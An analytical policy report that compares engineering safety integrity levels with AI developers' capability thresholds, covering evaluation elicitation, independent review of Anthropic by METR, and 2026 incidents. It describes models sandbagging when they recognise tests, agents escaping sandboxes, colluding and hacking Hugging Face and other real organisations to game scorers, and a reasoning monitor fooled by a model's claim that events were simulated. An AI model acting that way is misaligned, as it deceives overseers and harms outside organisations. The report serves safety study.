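A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out its abilities, whereas a relief valve performs the same however skilled the technician is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but such techniques can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, a single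 attempt will usually fail and make the model look incapable, but a tester who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise the right answer will succeed about 65% of the time.

Recognising the right answer also takes skill. In the trial, the models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and unsuitable materials, and a trained biologist would have caught more of these mistakes. Testers therefore have to decide how skilled a user to assume. If the threshold is about novices, clumsy questions are part of what they want to measure, but a determined group could practise for longer than four hours.

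A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes the results misleading. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Similarly, a model could notice that a question looks artificial and refuse a dangerous request it would otherwise answer, or deliberately do badly. If it could solve 60% of a set of problems but recognised half of them as tests and failed those on purpose, it would score 30%, and more tests of the same kind would only make testers more confident in that wrong figure.

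Testers can make the tests look more like ordinary work. They can also train the model briefly on similar problems and see whether its score rises more than such brief training could explain. Neither method is conclusive, because a model might still recognise a realistic test, and a large rise can have causes other than deliberate underperformance.

Finally, a correct grade can go out of date when somebody gives the model new tools. The novices had particular trouble assembling DNA because the models were poor at analysing sequences. Hong and colleagues say newer biology systems such as Biomni Lab have since reduced these errors. Connecting a general model to a tool that checks its sequences could remove this obstacle without any change to the model. The models also changed during the trial, as GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. A plant owner who replaces a pump knows that the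 safety analysis needs reviewing, but an AI developer may never learn which tools its customers have attached.

### Which mistake costs more?

Setting a level too low endangers people, while setting it too high wastes money, and companies notice the wasted money sooner. Khastgir and colleagues observe that carmakers always have a reason to prefer a lower ASIL. For instance, moving from ASIL B to C makes it "highly recommended" to test the finished code against the design model, which adds considerably to development costs. AI developers face similar pressure because stricter safeguards can delay a product and block legitimate biologists.

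When the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer that is unsure which of two tiers a model belongs in should usually choose the higher one, which has stricter safeguards. Suppose that wrongly choosing the lower tier would be 100 times as bad as wrongly choosing the higher one. The developer should then choose the higher tier whenever it thinks the model has more than about a 1% chance of belonging there.

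But a developer that always chooses the higher tier when in doubt will block vaccine research for little benefit, and outsiders won't know whether a high tier reflects evidence or caution. The developer should publish its reason along with the tier. It can also do the work that the higher tier would require without deciding whether the model belongs there. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Others have disputed how the threshold was applied later.

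Safety margins are a more systematic form of caution. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to set measurable risk thresholds and add margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is hard to choose how large a margin should be. Analysts in the machinery test often differed by two SILs, a hundredfold difference in the permitted failure rate, so a margin of one level would not have covered those differences. Anthropic could not reliably establish the sixfold margin in its first policy.

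Having a second team grade the same hazard independently is a better way to find out how large the error is, and a large disagreement would show which assumptions need checking. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff it takes. An AI developer has far fewer models to grade than a carmaker has hazards, and much more to lose from a wrong answer, so the extra work is easier to justify.

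Repeated laboratory trials would also help, particularly if they recorded which intermediate steps participants completed, because this shows progress even when hardly anyone finishes. Using the same tasks for each new generation of models would show whether the benefit is growing.

Frequent testing can also make each test worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But users can add a new tool to a model in an afternoon, so a developer also needs quick checks between rounds and a full assessment whenever a check shows an unexpected gain.

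## Who checks that the level is right?

Engineering standards require a safety system's assessors to be more independent of its developers when the possible harm is greater. AI developers decide their own models' tiers, and outsiders who review those decisions usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. In 2026 Anthropic gave the non-profit METR unusually deep access, and METR was less sure than Anthropic that the company's models were still below a threshold.

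### More danger, more distance

IEC 61508 calls the independent check a *functional safety assessment*. The assessors examine what the developers did and produced, and judge whether the system is safe enough. Part 1 of the 2010 edition distinguishes three degrees of independence. An *independent person* has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An *independent department* is separate from the departments that did the work. An *independent organisation* also has its own management and resources.

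The standard sets the minimum degree in two tables. One is based on the consequences of an accident and applies to most of the system's life, including the hazard analysis. The other is based on SIL and applies to the design and construction of the safety system. Both follow the same pattern, so this report combines them.

| Assessor | Minor injury, or SIL 1 | Serious permanent injury or one death, or SIL 2 | Several deaths, or SIL 3 | Very many deaths, or SIL 4 |
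|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Enough for familiar designs | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | More than the minimum | Better for new or complex designs | Enough for familiar designs | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | More than the minimum | More than the minimum | Better for new or complex designs | Required |

The trip system for the pressure vessel needed SIL 2. If the company has built many similar systems, an engineer who had no part in the project can assess the design. If this is its first, or the controller uses unfamiliar technology, the assessor should come from another department. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even for the lowest degree of independence, while a very large one may have an internal safety body separate enough to count as an independent organisation.

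The company must also give the assessors access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. The assessors have to finish an assessment before the hazard is present, which for the vessel means before anyone turns on the feed. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Regulators, insurers and customers may refuse to deal with a company that ignores a recommendation, though the recommendation does not shut a plant by itself.

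Carmakers use a finer scale. Part 2 of ISO 26262 grades the independence of *confirmation measures*, the reviews and audits that check a project's safety work, from I0 to I3. At I0 the check is optional, but the author of the work can't be the one who does it. At I1 the check is compulsory. At I2 the checker must come from another team and report to a different direct superior. At I3 the checker must come from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and release authority.

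| What the checker examines | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Plans for integration and testing | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Overall functional safety, by audit and assessment | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The first row is the most useful for AI. The hazard analysis determines the ASIL, so setting the ASIL too low would relax every later requirement, including the independence of later checks. ISO therefore requires the most independent reviewer for the hazard analysis, whatever ASIL it produces. By the same logic, an AI developer most needs an outside check when it decides that a model is below a threshold, because that decision excuses the developer from further work.

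A weakness of both standards is that the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. A consultant who rejects a design may not get the next contract. An I3 reviewer can even work for the carmaker and ultimately report to the same chief executive as the project team. Having separate managers protects a reviewer from pressure by the project team, but less well from pressure by a company that badly wants to launch the car.

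### Who decides at Anthropic?

The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy let more people object to a decision that had belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. To Mowshowitz, few of the new policy's commitments seem to matter, but those that do include the veto points for senior officers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent its public mission.

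The trust's power depends on the founders. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the trust would elect a majority of the board after the company goes public, but a special share would give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a specialist AI safety body. On IEC's scale, the trust is closer to an independent department than to an independent organisation.

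The policy also committed Anthropic to work towards comprehensive, public outside reviews of its Risk Reports. METR, which tests frontier models, has done several. Its May 2026 review (METR, 2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their wording could bias the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do the whole job. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including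 its own tests of the model.

An internal reviewer could have caught the miscounted answer, but would have found it harder to say publicly that the company's argument didn't support its conclusion.

### Was the research threshold met?

The disagreement in November concerned the same danger. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Declaring too late that the threshold has been reached would therefore delay those protections.

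In August, the public Risk Report said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

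**12 August to 29 October.** METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They studied internal data and held about 15 interviews.

On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. The company told TechCrunch that its current models had not reached the RSI threshold but that future ones might soon, according to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026).

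On 5 November, METR published its review of the Risk Report and a separate assessment of Anthropic's pace. In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

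**9 November.** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold.

**10 November.** In another amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic declared the threshold met, on the basis of models it expected to build.

The last two statements are consistent, since one is about a released model and the other about future ones. But someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold had not yet been reached. The public couldn't use the models that mattered most. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

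It is also odd that such an important safety determination appears in a prospectus. One likely reason is that a company can be sued for misleading investors, whereas nobody can easily sue it for misapplying its own safety policy. Anthropic's commercial incentives are also mixed. Stricter safeguards cost money, which gives it a reason to declare the threshold late. But Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, so some investors may have taken the declaration as good news.

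### How far the evidence went

METR's best-known figure comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the index alone is not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

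The interval also understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

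It also matters whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72, which is below the threshold of 2. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives 2.44, which is above it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August claim was about how much AI assistance had sped up its research, so the AI-only figures may be the relevant ones.

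In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Such a gain may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

METR's staff disagreed with one another, though most of those on the project settled on a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her comment that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

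Anthropic's public statement in August was defensible as a best guess, but it made a close call sound clear. The company's 2025 policy required a good case that a model was below a threshold before treating it as such. A central estimate just under 2, with a stated chance of being over 2, would hardly have met that requirement.

### The terms of review

An IEC assessor has access to all the relevant information, but METR's access has depended on what Anthropic agreed to, which has changed from one review to the next.

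| | October review of misalignment risk | November assessment of AI research | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests | Internal tools and staff, much as an employee would |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | The stated terms cover only redaction | No |
| What could it redact? | Any part | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance |

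The October review covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developer's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. After the company commented, METR made small changes to the wording and method but changed none of its conclusions.

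A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have vetoed an unfavourable one. If ten outside reviews are under way, five favourable and five critical, and the company blocks four of the critical ones, the public sees five favourable reviews and only one critical one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and METR's critical review in May did appear.

In November the problem was that Anthropic, given METR's full report of about 100 pages, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and mark where redactions mattered, but it accepted that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of runaway AI progress who thought the report was "missing too much".

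Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

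Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted. The subject may explain the difference, since details of how a company is speeding up its research are more useful to competitors than details of how it monitors its agents.

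In mid-October Anthropic announced better terms for the future, under which six METR staff would work inside the company as *embedded evaluators*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publish without permission, and can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

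METR is the only organisation with this status. Anthropic has two lower tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

### How independent is METR?

METR is more financially independent than many of the firms that certify industrial equipment. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time of the November assessment.

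METR's other ties to AI companies are harder to end. One co-author of that assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw. It also acknowledged in May that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small, and people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often worked or studied with those who build them.

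Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Both have daily contact with the company they examine, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, while METR comes in by invitation. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even without a fee at stake. Mother Jones reports that critics worry about this reliance on the company's cooperation.

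### Could the law require it?

Governments and companies have slowly started to move from inviting outside checks towards requiring them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by appointing a weak auditor.

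In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under such a law, a developer could not simply withdraw an evaluator's access after a bad review.

Critics question how strict Anthropic wants the law to be. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and require the government to meet a very high standard before blocking a model. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill. Amodei replied to Calvin, citing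 Anthropic's support for California's existing safety law and its delay in releasing Mythos.

Other proposals concern the auditors themselves. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. That could help exclude unqualified or dishonest auditors, but it would not require auditors to be more independent when they assess more dangerous models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, contains the proposal closest to IEC's table, a set of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels grade how much confidence an audit gives. The lowest involves a short review of a system, and the highest involves continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This links stricter checking to greater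 capability, but the level is set by developer, so a company's most and least dangerous models would fall under the same one.

Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator describe how much the company shares with each organisation, and they don't depend on the model's tier either. If a model crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, its reviewers would not automatically move from the lowest tier to the highest.

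Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and automated research both concern events that could kill very many people, which puts them in the last column of IEC's table by consequence. If developers applied that table, an independent organisation would have to make the assessment, and a decision by the developer's own executives would not be enough. If they also applied ISO's rule for hazard analysis, the same organisation would have to confirm any claim that a model was too weak to need the assessment.

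### The case against outside checks

Expertise is scarce. METR's team at Anthropic, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had eleven weeks to understand pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing budgets and staff surveys. They depended on Anthropic's staff to explain the data. Their view of what might slow progress down changed several times as more information arrived, so they weren't confident in the view they ended with. If a law suddenly required every frontier developer to have such a team for every model, many of the assessors would know less than the people they were assessing. A confident but mistaken approval could be worse than no approval.

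This is an argument for introducing the requirement gradually, starting with the few models near the most dangerous thresholds, and for paying to train more assessors. Anthropic already works with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but METR alone has done most of the work so far.

Sensitive knowledge may also leak. Someone who assesses biological risk may learn which questions get past the safeguards, and someone who assesses research may learn how to train a better model. Each extra person with access is one more whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. This is also a reason to take McCandlish's argument about a roadmap seriously.

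But that argument is much stronger against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a second reviewer. Another qualified organisation could read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality rules and say whether it agreed with METR, so the public would rely on two judgements instead of one. A government body could do this with more authority. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the unredacted material, though Congress would need its own experts to interpret it.

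Outside reviews can also be too slow. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models in November, and by then the company had finished training at least two newer ones. IEC's assessors have to finish before the hazard appears, which is practical when a plant takes years to build. A developer that trains a new model every month or two can't wait eleven weeks for each review and would be tempted to stop waiting. Embedded evaluators are a good solution because they can follow a model through training instead of starting from scratch when training ends.

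Evaluators based permanently at a developer risk adopting its view of problems, as people who share an office with a team for a year tend to do. Bank regulators face the same risk with resident examiners, and moving staff between companies is one way to reduce it. AI evaluators could rotate too if several developers offered equal access, and a levy on all developers could fund them without letting any company choose its own assessor. OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment, which would let METR or another organisation rotate its staff between the two companies.

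## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about each kind of level?

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The companies' capability tiers dealt mainly with release and theft, and did not cover how likely a model was to exceed its instructions. A functional safety analysis would have graded the barrier around each test, but only against escapes that somebody had thought of.

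### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as *agents*, programs in which a model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Each agent had its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

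Agents stuck on their tasks found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for the answers on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on its servers and took passwords and some private data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and put the number of agents at about 1,200 (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

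The agents were trying to cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt, and they spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. Many already had the right answer but had read that the scoring program also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

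### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model attacked a real organisation during an exercise. The model's task was to find a secret on the computers of a made-up company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and the connection was open.

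The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data, and malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

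### What did the tiers require?

Neither company's first full account of its incident gives the models' tiers, but other documents narrow them down. In September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, so in July neither of the models that attacked Hugging Face was officially above High. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High models need safeguards before release, and only Critical models also need them during development.

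Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 at CB-1, which meant ASL-3 protections. These don't address harm a model might do to outsiders during testing, and Anthropic's policy had no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

Both companies run cyber safeguards on the models they release. They deliberately left them off in these tests, because if a classifier blocks an attack, testers can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. Leaving them off is reasonable if the test environment is sealed, but it makes the seal much more important.

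Another problem is that developers must run the first tests before they know what protection the model needs, because the test results determine the tier and the tier determines the safeguards. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, according to the company's technical report. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical.

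The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out a related gap the year before. It welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. An integrity level is meant to specify this required level of assurance.

### Grading the isolation of a test

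An engineer would start with the accident, in which an agent under test damages systems outside the test. The safety function would be to block every connection the test doesn't need. It has to work whenever agents are running, so under IEC 61508 it would count as continuous and have a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

If the developer tolerates one break-in at an outside organisation every 100 years and assumes that every loss of isolation leads to a break-in, isolation may fail at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That rate falls within SIL 1, the lowest level.

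OpenAI's isolation fell far short of that. Agents got onto the internet without permission in May and July, and a model in training did so in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Three failures in about four months is roughly one per 1,000 hours, or 100 times the maximum rate SIL 1 allows. The estimate is crude because it counts time from the first failure and OpenAI rebuilt the barrier during that period, but neither flaw could account for a hundredfold gap.

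At Anthropic, the barrier was open before the exercises began. Engineers look for hidden faults like this with regular checks. If somebody accidentally opens a connection once every two years, the environment will be open about a quarter of the time with yearly checks and about 0.5% of the time with weekly checks. Anthropic's first incident happened in January, but the company didn't discover the open connection until July. Trying to reach an outside website before each exercise would probably have revealed it.

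A check like that would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the agents used flaws nobody knew about. To guard against unknown flaws, an engineer would want a second barrier that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. OpenAI's sandboxes were separate from one another, but they all relied on the same internal service, much as a sensor and a relief valve may share a pipe.

The engineer would also try to reduce the number of escape attempts. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. Removing any impossible tasks would have made the test safer without strengthening the barrier.

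All of this depends on somebody having listed the hazard. OpenAI's technical report lists uncontrolled internet traffic among the risks the barrier was meant to address, so an analyst would probably have included a lone agent getting online. The analyst would have had more trouble foreseeing that agents in separate tests would pool their discoveries, which made the escape much more dangerous. The analyst might also have underestimated the harm. Anthropic says that a test with only made-up companies can appear low-risk, and an analyst using a risk graph would have given such a test a low level or none.

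### The same ability, different behaviour

A capability tier leaves out a model's *propensity* to misbehave, meaning how often it tries to do something harmful without being asked.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, although the underlying model was just as capable. An isolation barrier that would have faced 100 escape attempts a year would then face one. If everything else stayed the same, that reduction would equal two steps on the SIL scale.

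Anthropic found that, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The internal research model, which was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that attack from earlier points, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped only by luck.

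Propensity is hard to grade with a single percentage because it changes with the situation. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A developer that justified weaker isolation by a low measured propensity for misbehaviour would be taking a considerable risk.

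### A dangerous ability or ordinary lapses?

Defenders of capability tiers can argue that OpenAI's framework had identified the right danger. The April 2025 version tracked cybersecurity, and the July agents came close to the level it called Critical because they exploited unknown flaws in real systems without human help. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the strength of the barrier has to depend on the capability of the model inside it.

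This argument fits Anthropic's incidents less well. Its models gained access using basic, well-known techniques, so a cyber threshold set at the level of exceptional hackers would not have covered them.

The other reading is that people made ordinary mistakes. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same activity, and they advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. The advisory firm IANS gives this reading in the title of its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

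Outside investigators could say less about those early mistakes because their review did not cover the warnings in May. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic also had to explain why it did not notice the incidents for months. It began looking for them two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

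At first Anthropic largely favoured the second reading, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It later revised this view in a fuller assessment, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

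Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended. The lapses explain why the models could reach outsiders, but not why a model with an open connection attacked them. Some of the agents at OpenAI had the same opportunity and refused to join in. A better-behaved model would have been a second layer of protection when the seal failed, but neither company's tier required anyone to show how dependable the model's behavior was.

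### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced its main changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework so that these safeguards apply across training and deployment.

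Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. Anthropic's new practices apply to every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

| Weakness | OpenAI's response | Anthropic's response |
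|---|---|---|
| Too few barriers | Separate network controls around each sandbox and the wider computing cluster | Hardened sandboxes, explicit limits in the instructions and live monitoring |
| Unnoticed gaps | Repeated simulated attacks on the barriers | A check of the configuration before every evaluation, and supervised escape attempts by the model |
| Impossible tasks | Training that rewards models for stopping safely | Confirmation that each task can be solved |
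| Slow reactions | Staff should pause the work if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | A monitor that ends the task and alerts a person |

An engineer who maintains a trip system would recognize most of these measures. But neither company said in its August announcement how often isolation is allowed to fail, so staff have no target for judging the results of their checks.

The September failure was an early test of OpenAI's new monitoring. A configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also replayed the July incident and found that the new system would have raised an alarm more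 than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence of how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had used lessons from July to improve them.

By November OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continually try to break out of the research environment, which tests its barriers against the kind of ability they must withstand.

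## Can the two kinds of level be combined?

Several schemes already combine capability with risk. Some use a limit on risk to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Others grade software by how much control people give it and how bad the harm could be. They work best when someone knows where the software will run, but a model's developer often doesn't.

An example can show how the two kinds of level differ. Suppose a developer builds a coding agent on a general-purpose model and sells it to many companies. The agent reads a customer's software, writes changes and tests them. A games studio has a programmer approve each change before players receive it, while a power company lets the agent install its own changes on the software that runs the grid. An intruder with a stolen password could also use the agent to break into another company's computers.

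### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Raman and colleagues point out that a capability threshold can reflect an unstated view of how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues want developers to state that view. A developer would first set a limit on risk, then draw up a *risk model*, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. The capability threshold would be the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit. The developer would also use the model to choose safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit.

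Suppose the coding agent may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a region. If 20 criminal groups a year would attempt such an attack with its help, the agent may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. Security specialists then judge which ability would exceed that limit. They might choose the ability to find unknown flaws in grid software without human guidance. If tests show that the agent can do this, it needs the safeguards, whether the customer is the studio or the power company.

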